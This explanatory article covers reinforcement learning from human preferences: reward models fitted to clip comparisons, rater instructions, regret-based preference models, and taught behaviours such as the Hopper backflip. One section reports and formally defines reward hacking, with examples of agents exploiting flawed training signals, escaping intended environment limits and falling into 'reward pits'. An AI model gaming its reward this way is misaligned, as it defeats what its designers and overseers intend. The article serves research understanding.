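# New behaviours learned from human preferences in simulation, and how to judge them from video

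## How agents learn a reward from people's choices between video clips

Reinforcement learning from human preferences is a method for training an agent, a computer program that acts in some world, when nobody can write code that specifies what it should do. A person watches pairs of short videos of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A model learns to predict those choices, and the agent trains to do whatever the model scores highly. The version that became standard comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. They tested it on simulated robots and Atari games, and trained some behaviours that no one had written a reward for, including a backflip.

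The method is now best known for its use in language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in November 2026, describes it as one part of "post-training", which turns a raw language model into a useful one. Post-training also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Language models still use the same template, which *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes as collecting preference data, fitting a reward model and optimising a policy against it. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferences, as *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) notes. Researchers also still use preference learning in simulation. *PAWS* (2026) applies it to robotic manipulation and locomotion,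 and *MAPL* (2026) trains legged robots using pretrained models as judges. Preference methods remain relatively unexplored in legged locomotion, according to *MAPL*, because a walking robot has to meet several objectives at once.

### Agents, rewards and the worlds they train in

At each timestep an agent receives an observation, such as the angles of its joints or the current screen of a game, and chooses an action, such as twisting one joint or pushing the joystick. Its policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning the environment also returns a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the policy by trial and error to raise the total reward over time. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking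 it.

Trial and error can take thousands of hours of experience, so researchers run it in a simulator, a program that computes what each action would do and can run much faster than real time. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, present an open-source library that gives agents a standard connection to such worlds. A few of these worlds come up again and again:

- **The Hopper** is a flat, one-legged figure made of a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot, according to the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* page, and the agent moves it by applying torque at three hinges.
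- **The Half-Cheetah** is a two-dimensional runner with nine body parts and six joints that the agent can drive, as the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* page sets out.
- **The Walker** adds a second leg to the Hopper, which brings it to seven body parts and six hinges in the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D* description.
- **Atari games** reach the agent through *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), an interface to hundreds of titles for the Atari 2600 console. One of them, Enduro, is a motor race in which the player must overtake 200 cars on the first day and 300 on each later day, by the Farama Foundation's *Enduro* account.

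Each of these environments has its own reward, the benchmark score. For the three robots, the score rises with speed to the right and falls slightly with effort; the Hopper and the Walker also receive a fixed amount for every timestep they stay up. These rewards don't help a designer who wants a different behaviour. In the current default version of the Hopper, a torso tilt of more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) counts as unhealthy and ends the attempt, so an agent trained on the benchmark score could never complete a backflip.

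### Why people compare clips

Writing a new reward can be hard. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. They explain that the reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and that a simple formula that roughly fits the task will often produce behaviour that increases the reward without completing the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same project, describes the backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify".

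When a hand-written reward formula fails, designers often turn to demonstrations. A person must then perform the task or steer the robot through it, and both are difficult if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. A person could also reward the agent live in the simulator, but would have to be there for all of the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice it needs. In the 2017 experiments, the agent instead practised using a reward learned from people's feedback, and people gave that feedback on less than one per cent of its interactions with its environment.

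This approach assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state this assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and concede exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. Where the assumption holds, the rater, who compares the clips, only needs to recognise a good result. The learning algorithm has to work out which earlier actions led to it, a problem reinforcement learning researchers call credit assignment.

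Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because they found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks. Rewards on those tasks also vary widely in size, which causes less trouble when the model only has to predict which clip a person will prefer than when it has to predict the exact total reward. Comparing two short clips takes a person only slightly longer than comparing two still frames, and the model learns considerably more from the answer.

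### The training loop

Training starts with a policy that acts at random. The software records it, cuts out clips of one to two seconds and shows a rater two of them side by side. The rater can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". In the 2017 experiments, raters took three to five seconds on an average pair. Each recorded answer is called a label. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards pairs marked "can't tell". On the robot tasks, a quarter of all labels came from the initial random stage.

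A neural network, the learned reward, is then trained to fit the labels collected so far. It takes an observation and an action and outputs a number for that moment. The agent then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using this number in place of the reward that the environment would normally return. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy in small steps towards actions that earned more reward, because these can handle a reward that keeps changing.

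The learned reward keeps changing because the agent acts, the rater labels clips and the reward model is fitted to those labels all at the same time. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that no earlier clip showed, and the rater receives new clips of them. The rater is asked to compare clips less often as training goes on. On the robot tasks, the schedule halved the labelling rate by the two-millionth timestep.

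In the robot experiments, the rater watches a video, but the network that learns the reward is given only the simulator's own readings, which for a body like the Hopper's are joint angles and velocities. It has to find a pattern in those readings that matches what the rater liked on screen. In the Atari games, the network is also given the picture, four successive frames at a time.

Christiano and colleagues also took care that the agent could learn what to do only from the labels. They blacked out the score display in the Atari games. In the simulated robot tasks, they let each attempt continue after a fall, because ending it would have given the agent a hint that falling is bad.

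The first experiments tested whether the loop could recover a goal at all, using tasks with a known benchmark score. The score was hidden from the agent and used to measure its performance. With 700 labels, the agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. Results on the Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 labels from people, the agents learned substantially on most games but failed to clear even the first level of Qbert. Some experiments instead used synthetic labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher benchmark score. On most robot tasks, labels from people were between half as useful and equally useful as synthetic ones. They did better than synthetic labels on the Ant task, where raters were told to prefer the robot upright. However, small differences between the curves for human and synthetic labels mean little, because each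 human-label curve comes from a single training run, while the synthetic-label curves average three or five.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run with about 5,000 labels cost only $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

### From choices to numbers

A label says only that one clip beat another. To get from there to a number for every moment, the method borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Here the contestants are clips, and a clip's strength is the sum of the learned reward over its timesteps. Write $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ for the learned reward at timestep $t$, given observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The predicted probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

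$$\hat{P}[1 \succ 2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Suppose the rewards in clip 1 add up to 2.0 and those in clip 2 to 0.5. The exponentials of these totals are 7.39 and 1.65. Dividing 7.39 by the sum of the exponentials, 9.04, gives a predicted probability of about 0.82 that a rater will choose clip 1.

Fitting means adjusting the network until such predictions agree with the labels. The measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the labelled pairs in the database $D$:

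$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{D} \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat{P}[1 \succ 2] + \mu(2) \log \hat{P}[2 \succ 1] \Big)$$

Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the rater chose clip 1, 0 if the rater chose clip 2, and one half for a tie, and $\mu(2)$ is $1 - \mu(1)$. If the rater in the example picks clip 1, as predicted, the pair adds 0.20 to the loss. If the rater picks clip 2, it adds 1.70, and fitting will push the two sums closer together or reverse their order. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for methods of this kind, treats the same step as binary classification, where the task is to predict which of two clips the rater will choose.

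People also make mistakes, on easy pairs as well as hard ones. In the plain formula, the probability of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap between the clips grows, so one careless click on an obvious pair can incur a very large penalty and distort the fit. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random. The prediction in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.79. The assumption caps the prediction at 0.95 and the penalty for a contrary answer at 3.0, however large the gap.

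Three properties of the formula can cause problems later. It uses only the difference between the two clips' summed rewards, so sums of 12.0 and 10.5 give the same probability, 0.82, as sums of 2.0 and 0.5. A learned reward therefore has no natural zero, and a high value doesn't prove that the behaviour is good in any absolute sense. The formula also ignores the order of moments within a clip, so a clip that starts well and ends badly scores the same as one with those moments reversed. Finally, each label applies to a whole clip, so it doesn't identify which of the 15 to 60 timesteps in a 1.5-second clip of a robot task the rater liked.

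The formula generously assumes that raters' mistakes are random and more frequent when two clips are close in reward. A rater who always favours the faster clip, whatever the instructions say, is making a systematic mistake, and the model will learn that habit as though it were part of the goal. *B-Pref* warns that unmodelled bias of this sort can lead to poor inferences about what the rater wants, and *PAWS* repeats the caution about biases in human preferences five years later.

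### Several reward models and the pairs they disagree on

Many different learned rewards would fit a few hundred labels about equally well. Christiano and colleagues train an ensemble of three networks instead of one. They draw a separate random sample of the labels for each network, with repeats allowed, so the three are trained on somewhat different data. For each network they also hold back 1/e of the labels, about 37 per cent, to check how well it predicts answers outside its training data. They then put the three networks' rewards on a common scale and average them to get the reward the agent receives.

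The ensemble also helps choose which pairs of clips the rater sees. The software draws ten times as many candidate pairs as the rater will see, has each member predict the winner of every pair, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks give clip 1 a 0.90, 0.55 and 0.15 chance of winning, the rater's label will help resolve their disagreement. If they give it 0.80, 0.82 and 0.81, they already agree, and the rater's time is better spent on another pair.

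The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to show raters the pairs of clips on which the networks disagree most. Christiano and colleagues compared this rule with picking pairs at random and found that it made performance worse on some tasks. They call it a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose each pair by how much the rater's answer was expected to improve the result. The rule can also miss mistakes that all three networks share, because those mistakes produce no disagreement.

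### From intention to behaviour

Between what a designer has in mind and what the agent finally does there are four hand-overs:

intended behaviour → instructions to raters → labels → learned reward → the agent's behaviour

Leike and colleagues divide the work into learning what to achieve, which covers the first three steps, up to the learned reward, and learning how to achieve it, which is the fourth. Any of these steps can fail, and the 2017 experiments include material relevant to each.

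Instructions to raters can leave out part of what the designer wants. The contractors who rated the Walker were told to prefer the clip in which the joint between its limbs moved to the right, and to use height as the tie-breaker. A Walker that hopped on one leg and trailed the other would fully satisfy these instructions, even if the designer had pictured a different gait.

Labels can depart from the instructions. Christiano and colleagues suspect that raters made mistakes and that contractors judged the same run by different standards. In Qbert, they think the short clips may have been confusing. A rater can also follow the instructions and still misjudge what happened, for example when a robot hand is between the camera and an object and seems to be holding it.

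The learned reward can differ from the labels people would have given if they had compared more clips. Contractors worked at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow range of situations, and the network extrapolates outside that range.

Finally, the agent may not find the behaviour that the learned reward favours. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with Enduro for this reason, because a car that steers at random rarely passes another. The raters happened to help by rewarding any progress towards passing, which let the agent learn in smaller steps.

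A bad result can look the same on video whichever stage of training failed, but each failure needs a different fix. Because the learned reward is separate from the agent, checking it helps to narrow down the cause. If the bad behaviour gets a high learned reward, the fault lies in that reward or in an earlier stage. If it gets a low one while better behaviour would score higher, the agent has not yet learned to maximise the reward, and new instructions to the raters will do little to help.

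### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the agent succeeds at the last step, increasing the reward it is trained to maximise, but still doesn't behave as the designer wanted. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for minimising visible clutter and stuffs things into the wrong cabinets and under tables. They sort the real cases they collected into five overlapping categories, two of which bear directly on this problem. In one, the agent exploits a flawed training signal, and in the other it escapes limits that the developers believed the environment imposed.

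Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under one reward function, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total under another, with later rewards discounted in both. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

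$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If the first function is the learned reward and the second is the true one, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the value that the agent maximises and lowers the value that the designer cares about. If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are unhackable, and no change of policy that raises the first value can lower the second.

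In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 under the robot's reward and 1 under the owner's, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 under the robot's and 2 under the owner's. The two rewards rank these plans in opposite orders, so they are hackable. If the robot's reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards become unhackable, even though the kitchen is still left out. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe, depending on how much the missing parts are worth compared with the parts it includes.

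*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition canonical but "particularly strict". Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes every policy, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Less trivial unhackable pairs always exist for any finite set of policies. A reward fitted to a few hundred labels will almost never reproduce the true ranking exactly, so almost every learned reward is hackable by this definition.

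However, Skalse and colleagues are explicit that a hackable pair of reward functions is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking in a particular training run. Their definition counts every reversal, including those where the learned reward undervalues excellent behaviour that the agent would never have found anyway. They give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They advise using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

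On the benchmark tasks, the simulator outputs a number, $J_2$, to validate against. No such number exists for the behaviours that make the method worth having, so Christiano and colleagues relied instead on a person's opinion of how well the agent had met a goal stated in ordinary language.

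## Telling raters which behaviour counts as better

When a task has no benchmark score, designers specify what the agent should do mainly through their instructions to raters. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors one or two sentences about a task before they compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips. For every task, contractors had to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only events "you actually witness in the clip".

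### What the 2017 contractors read

For most of the robots, the contractors also received ranked criteria or a rule for awkward cases:

- **Hopper:** movement to the right came first, and moving left was worse than standing still. Height broke ties.
- **Ant:** standing upright came first and, failing that, a high centre. If both robots were upright, or neither was, the faster one to the right won. This leaves it unclear whether height or speed should decide between two fallen robots.
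- **Reacher:** a robot arm had to keep a green dot close to a red one. Being near for part of the clip and far for the rest was worse than staying at a middling distance throughout.
- **Pendulum:** a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen beat one that was off the screen.

The Reacher rule covers how to compare a steady distance with a varying one, which "keep the dots close" does not. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at distance 0 and half at distance 2, while another stays at distance 1. If the reward falls in proportion to distance, the two clips tie. For the steady arm to score higher, the learned reward has to fall faster as the distance grows. Penalising the square of the distance would do this, because it averages 2 for the first arm and 1 for the second.

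For Atari, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes, because short clips often don't reveal what a game is about. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so extra lives or a later level did not count in its favour. They treated a clip as average play if the agent had died before it began, but as bad if the death might be visible in even one frame. These rules suit a reward model fitted to reward sums within each clip, because credit for earlier success would be assigned to the wrong moments.

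Enduro had two sets of instructions. In the ordinary version, the agent should pass as many cars as it can and avoid being passed. In "even mode", it should stay level with the other cars, neither passing them nor being passed. A clip of skilful overtaking that would win under the first set should therefore lose under the second. The game's score counts overtaken cars, so it cannot measure success in even mode. The even-mode instructions also told the contractors that "not having any around is OK too", so an agent could satisfy them by finding an empty stretch of road, without driving level with anyone.

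### Costs that don't show on screen

The standard rewards for the simulated robots include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque. Keeping it would have meant scoring the agents partly on something they couldn't learn from the labels.

That was a sensible choice for an experiment, but it leaves a problem for anyone who cares about force. Two robots can move almost identically on screen while one uses much more force at its joints, and a careful rater will call that a tie. The reward model in these experiments received the agent's actions as input, so it could in principle have learned to penalise force, but the labels didn't teach it to. A designer who wants gentle movement has to add a written penalty to the learned reward or show raters the force beside the clip.

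### When raters want something other than the score

Raters can also see everything relevant and still value it differently from a hand-written reward. Sometimes the reward is at fault. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* that hand-written rewards for drone stunts agreed with human judgment only 60.7 per cent of the time. In Atari, though, some of the raters' ideas about good play led to bad play.

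Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games. Each agent first imitated an expert's recorded play, then trained on a reward learned from either synthetic labels or contractors' labels. As in 2017, the contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. Their labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider. Results were about equal in most games, but the contractors' labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

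In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores dangerous rooms. The contractors marked down clips in which the agent died, although the game's score has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive. Their preference seems reasonable, but if raters always prefer standing still to an attempted jump that ends in death, the agent learns to stand still. Careless labelling also contributed, since this game was unusually sensitive to errors at the rate the contractors made them.

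In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. After a miss, the game restarts with a ball that is easy to hit, so it was sometimes worth dropping one ball to get an easy hit on the next. The 2017 instructions for Breakout may have encouraged this preference, because they list hitting the ball before breaking the blocks, which earns points.

Contractors also tried to help the agent explore by preferring clips in which it seemed to be heading somewhere promising. Ibarz and colleagues had expected these hints to help in the hardest games, but the hints created what the researchers call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. The pits formed even though new labels kept arriving, whereas the lasting exploits in the same study appeared only when the researchers froze the learned reward.

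These cases are limited evidence, because there was only one run with human labels in each setting and a disagreement with the game score isn't automatically a mistake. Ibarz and colleagues did check whether the reward model was failing to fit its labels. With synthetic labels, it matched the true score reasonably well in most games, which suggests that the problem came from the human labels. The dropped balls and the reward pits are also failures by the raters' own standards, since nobody was trying to teach either.

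### Reward collected or decisions made

The contractors who rewarded a promising direction were judging where a clip would lead. The Bradley-Terry formula has no place for that, since it counts only the reward collected within each clip, known as the clip's *partial return*. In a shorter form, with $r_t$ for the reward at timestep $t$, it reads

$$P[1 \succ 2] = \text{logistic}\Big(\sum_t r_t^1 - \sum_t r_t^2\Big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

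Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are closer to judging the quality of the decisions, which they measure by *regret*. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent could still collect from situation $s$ if it acted perfectly from then on. In a world without chance events, a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ has

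$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_T)\Big)$$

$$P[1 \succ 2] = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}_2 - \text{regret}_1\big)$$

Regret is what the agent threw away during the clip. It's zero if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips start five steps from the goal and last two steps. The agent walks towards the goal in clip 1 and away from it in clip 2. Both clips have a return of −2, so the partial-return formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. Clip 1 ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Clip 2 ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret formula therefore gives clip 1 a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

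The two rules can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a brick wall in a clip that stops just before the crash, and another car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points for hitting something, so the first clip is better by partial return but worse by regret. A contractor who followed the 2017 rule exactly, and judged only events in the clip, would have to choose the car about to crash.

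Chance events need a more general version of regret, which compares each action's *average* result with that of the best action:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting perfectly afterwards. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even in a clip where the ticket wins.

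The 2022 study used a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to find out which rule people follow. A van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep, with a small penalty for each move. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers could calculate the regret and partial return of every path they showed. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret formula and 0.62 for partial return, against 0.69 for guessing (lower is better). The regret formula therefore gave people's answers a typical probability of roughly 57 per cent, and partial return roughly 54. Regret describes people's choices better, but leaves much about them unexplained.

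There is also a mathematical argument for regret. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited labels based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best policies as the true one, and that labels based on partial return sometimes are not. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to win or lose, a loss scores -10 points, and declining scores 0. The gamble is worth taking if a win scores 11 points, but not if it scores 9. In both cases, a rater who always prefers the clip with more reward will rank winning above declining and declining above losing, so the labels don't determine whether gambling is better than declining. Ibarz and colleagues ran into a similar limit in Atari games, where choosing 11 points over 10 produces the same label as choosing 100 over 10. Their Seaquest agents never learned to come up for air, partly because the labels didn't convey how much more bringing divers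 to the surface was worth than shooting enemies.

Partial return also fails badly when an attempt can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length. But in the game where the player loses 1 point per step, the player would now gain 1 point per step, and the best policy would be never to reach the goal. Knox and colleagues suspect that this weakness is part of the reason researchers often make every attempt last equally long.

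Regret also has a practical drawback, because the software must estimate perfect play under a reward it is still learning. That is manageable on a small grid but much harder for a robot. Raters must also be able to recognise good decisions, which is a lot to expect. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that takes into account a clip's final state and action, without assuming that the rater fully understands how the world responds to actions.

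*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains how the partial-return formula could have worked so well even if people judge by regret. In that case, the network's output for an action is not a reward but an approximation of how far that action falls short of the best one available. The best action should therefore get 0 and every other action a negative number. An agent trained on the exact values would still find the best policies, and more easily than usual, because the number it receives at each moment is enough to identify the right action.

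With exact values, no loop that brings the agent back to where it started can earn more than 0. But if the network sets some values slightly too high, the agent may be able to keep gaining reward by going round a loop forever. This is a plausible explanation of the reward pits in Atari, where raters approved of movement in a promising direction and the agent ended up repeating itself.

The dispute also affects experiments with synthetic raters, because their choices follow partial return exactly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that labels based on partial return don't match human judgments on short clips, and that simulated labels should follow regret instead. Results from synthetic raters on short clips may therefore be a poor guide to what a system would learn from human labels.

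### Teaching raters to fit the formula

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how raters answer rather than change the formula to suit them, mostly in the same delivery game. They showed each path's partial return or regret beside it, taught people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. The table gives the share of choices that fitted each rule, first for a control group and then for a group steered towards that rule.

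| What the researchers changed | Fit with partial return | Fit with regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Taught people to calculate it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Reworded the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In all four control groups, people's choices already fitted regret better than partial return. People who had learned a rule rated how often they agreed with it on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

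Displaying the quantity worked for both rules, which gives some support for showing raters a hidden penalty such as force. But the software must already be able to calculate whatever it displays. It can calculate force but not regret, because regret depends on the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal.

An easy way to tell raters which behaviour counts as better is to reword the question. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. Each group had only nine people, and the researchers had discarded answers from 33 of the 60 people they recruited because they failed checks of understanding or attention. Less carefully screened raters might respond differently.

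When people had learned to judge by partial return, their labels agreed better with the partial-return formula, but rewards fitted to those labels with that formula still often produced poor behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a shortage of pairs in which one path reached the end early. The results improved when they added 50 such pairs with synthetic labels.

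The 2017 rule was to judge only what happens in the clip, which in effect means judging by partial return. The Atari contractors in 2018 had the same rule but still rewarded promising directions. People's choices in the delivery game also depended partly on where a path led, however the question was worded. Designers therefore can't assume that raters will apply the standard as written.

One way to find out why raters prefer a clip is to ask them. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters record a reason with each choice, and the reward model learns to predict both. The two clips being compared also share the same start, goal and obstacles, whereas the 2017 clips generally began in different situations. The value of the starting state, $V^*(s_0)$, is therefore the same for both clips and cancels out, so neither clip has an advantage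 from where its agent began.

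## Teaching a wanted new behaviour, from the backflip to drone stunts

On the benchmark tasks, people's labels replaced a reward that already existed. Christiano and colleagues then used the same settings to teach three behaviours for which no benchmark had a reward. The best known is a backflip by the one-legged Hopper robot. Teaching it took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, or about four seconds per choice, while the agent practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, by OpenAI's count. The robot learned to consistently flip backwards, land upright and repeat.

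The 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips made 45 minutes of video, about one per cent of the agent's practice. Much of that video can't have shown a backflip. If the usual schedule held, around 225 of the comparisons came from the initial stage, when the robot moved at random. Early on, the rater might have had to choose a robot that toppled backwards over one that toppled forwards, and later one that made a half turn over one that only toppled.

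### The formula that took two hours

For comparison, the OpenAI team spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. Their code amounts to this formula, which gives the reward at each timestep:

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,b)$$

The Farama Foundation's list of the Hopper's sensor readings makes it possible to decode each term:

- $\omega$ is the speed at which the torso rotates backwards, in radians per second. It is negative when the torso rolls forwards.
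- $h$ is the height of the torso in metres. The Hopper starts at about 1.25.
- $p$ multiplies the torque at each of the three joints by the speed at which that joint is turning, and adds up the results. It is large when the joints push hard in the direction they are already moving.
- $b$ is the speed at which the robot travels backwards, in metres per second.

Suppose the torso is 1.5 metres up and rolling backwards at 5 radians per second, with $p$ at 2 and $b$ at 1. The reward is 5 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.2 + 0.05), or 8.5. If the torso rolled forwards at the same speed, with everything else the same, the reward would be −8.5. A Hopper that isn't rotating gets no reward, however high it jumps, because the sum in the brackets, which includes height, is multiplied by $\omega$.

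Adding up rotation speed over time gives the angle turned. The Hopper acts every 0.008 seconds, so a full backward turn of 2π radians earns 2π ÷ 0.008, or about 785, before the bonuses. A forward turn loses the same amount, so rocking back and forth gains nothing from this term. This arithmetic holds up to 10 radians per second, the fastest rotation the simulator reports. More backflips in a given time therefore earn more reward, which made the formula useful to other researchers. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) used it to train a baseline agent.

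The formula has no term for landing upright, or for finishing one flip before starting the next. It also rewards the robot for forceful joint movements, whereas the standard Hopper reward penalizes large torques. The agent trained on the formula learned to backflip, but OpenAI judged its backflip "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from labels.

That is the team's opinion of its own method, based on two animations. The time comparison also slightly favours the learned reward, since reusing the formula takes no human time and another researcher can read it, find the missing landing term and add one. Correcting the learned reward requires more labels. Still, the person giving labels never had to work out that a backflip involves angular velocity, or how much height should count.

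### On one leg, and level with the traffic

For the second behaviour, Christiano and colleagues taught the Half-Cheetah, the two-dimensional runner, to move forward while standing on one leg. This used 800 comparisons and also took less than an hour. The robot's benchmark score rises with forward speed and has no term for which legs touch the ground, so it could not have distinguished this gait from an ordinary run.

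The third behaviour was driving level with other cars in the racing game Enduro, which took roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. The agent stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars for "a substantial fraction of the episode". Christiano and colleagues did not report the fraction, although someone could have counted the frames in which a car drew ahead or fell behind. Driving on an empty road was also acceptable under the instructions, but the agent did learn to drive alongside traffic.

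The driving agent also made mistakes when the background changed. In Enduro, the networks' only input was the picture. The race runs through snow, fog and darkness, which can change most of the pixels on the screen while the cars stay where they are. With labels from one kind of scenery, the networks may not have learned which parts of the picture to ignore, though the 2017 experiments don't show whether the learned reward or the policy was at fault.

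### From 900 comparisons to 50

Four years later, *PEBBLE* (2021) reported teaching Hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. The same method taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200 comparisons, and a cart to swing a pole with 50. Each clip lasted one second, and no behaviour took more than an hour of human time. Two changes to the training loop reduced the amount of human feedback needed.

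The first is to let the agent explore before anyone labels anything. A random policy mostly produces clips of a robot collapsing in much the same way, and comparing them tells the reward model little. *PEBBLE* therefore begins with a period in which the agent earns reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Merk and colleagues, who later borrowed this step for their drones, write the reward as

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{(k)} \rVert$$

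Here $s$ is the agent's current situation, described by its sensor readings, and $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar situation in its experience. If that neighbour is 0.1 away, the reward is −2.3; if it is 2 away, the reward is 0.7. The agent therefore learns to try many postures and movements without any information about what people want, so the first pair of clips a rater sees differ in ways worth comparing.

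The second change is that *PEBBLE* uses an "off-policy" algorithm, which keeps its past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The policy-gradient algorithms of 2017 used each batch of experience to adjust the policy, then collected a new batch. Reusing experience greatly reduces the practice needed, but it causes a problem when the reward is changing. Suppose the agent made a half turn early on and the reward model gave it 0.2. After more labels, the model would give the same half turn 0.9, but the stored record would still hold 0.2, and the agent would keep learning from the outdated reward. *PEBBLE* therefore recalculates the reward for all the stored experience whenever the model changes, so one new label can alter what the agent learns from thousands of old moments.

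The drop from 900 to 50 doesn't isolate the effect of these two ideas, because the learning algorithm and the clip length also changed, and nobody scored both backflips on the same scale. A better test in the same work added the two ideas one at a time on a four-legged walking task, with synthetic labels. Relabelling improved the results a great deal, and exploration before labelling improved them further.

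*PEBBLE* also reports a case where the benchmark was at fault. The two-legged Walker robot earned the maximum benchmark score while walking on only one leg. The reward had no term for using both legs, so the score alone gave no reason to collect human labels. After a person made 200 comparisons, the Walker used both legs and moved more naturally.

### Behaviours that need counting

A double backflip is harder to teach than a single one because the robot has to jump higher and the reward model has to distinguish the first turn from the second. The reward model of 2017 rates each moment separately, but a single set of sensor readings doesn't show how many times the Hopper has turned since it left the ground. *Preference Transformer* (2023) replaced it with a model that also uses the preceding moments. With 300 comparisons from people, the Hopper learned to turn twice in each jump, while an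 agent whose reward model rated each moment separately failed to learn it.

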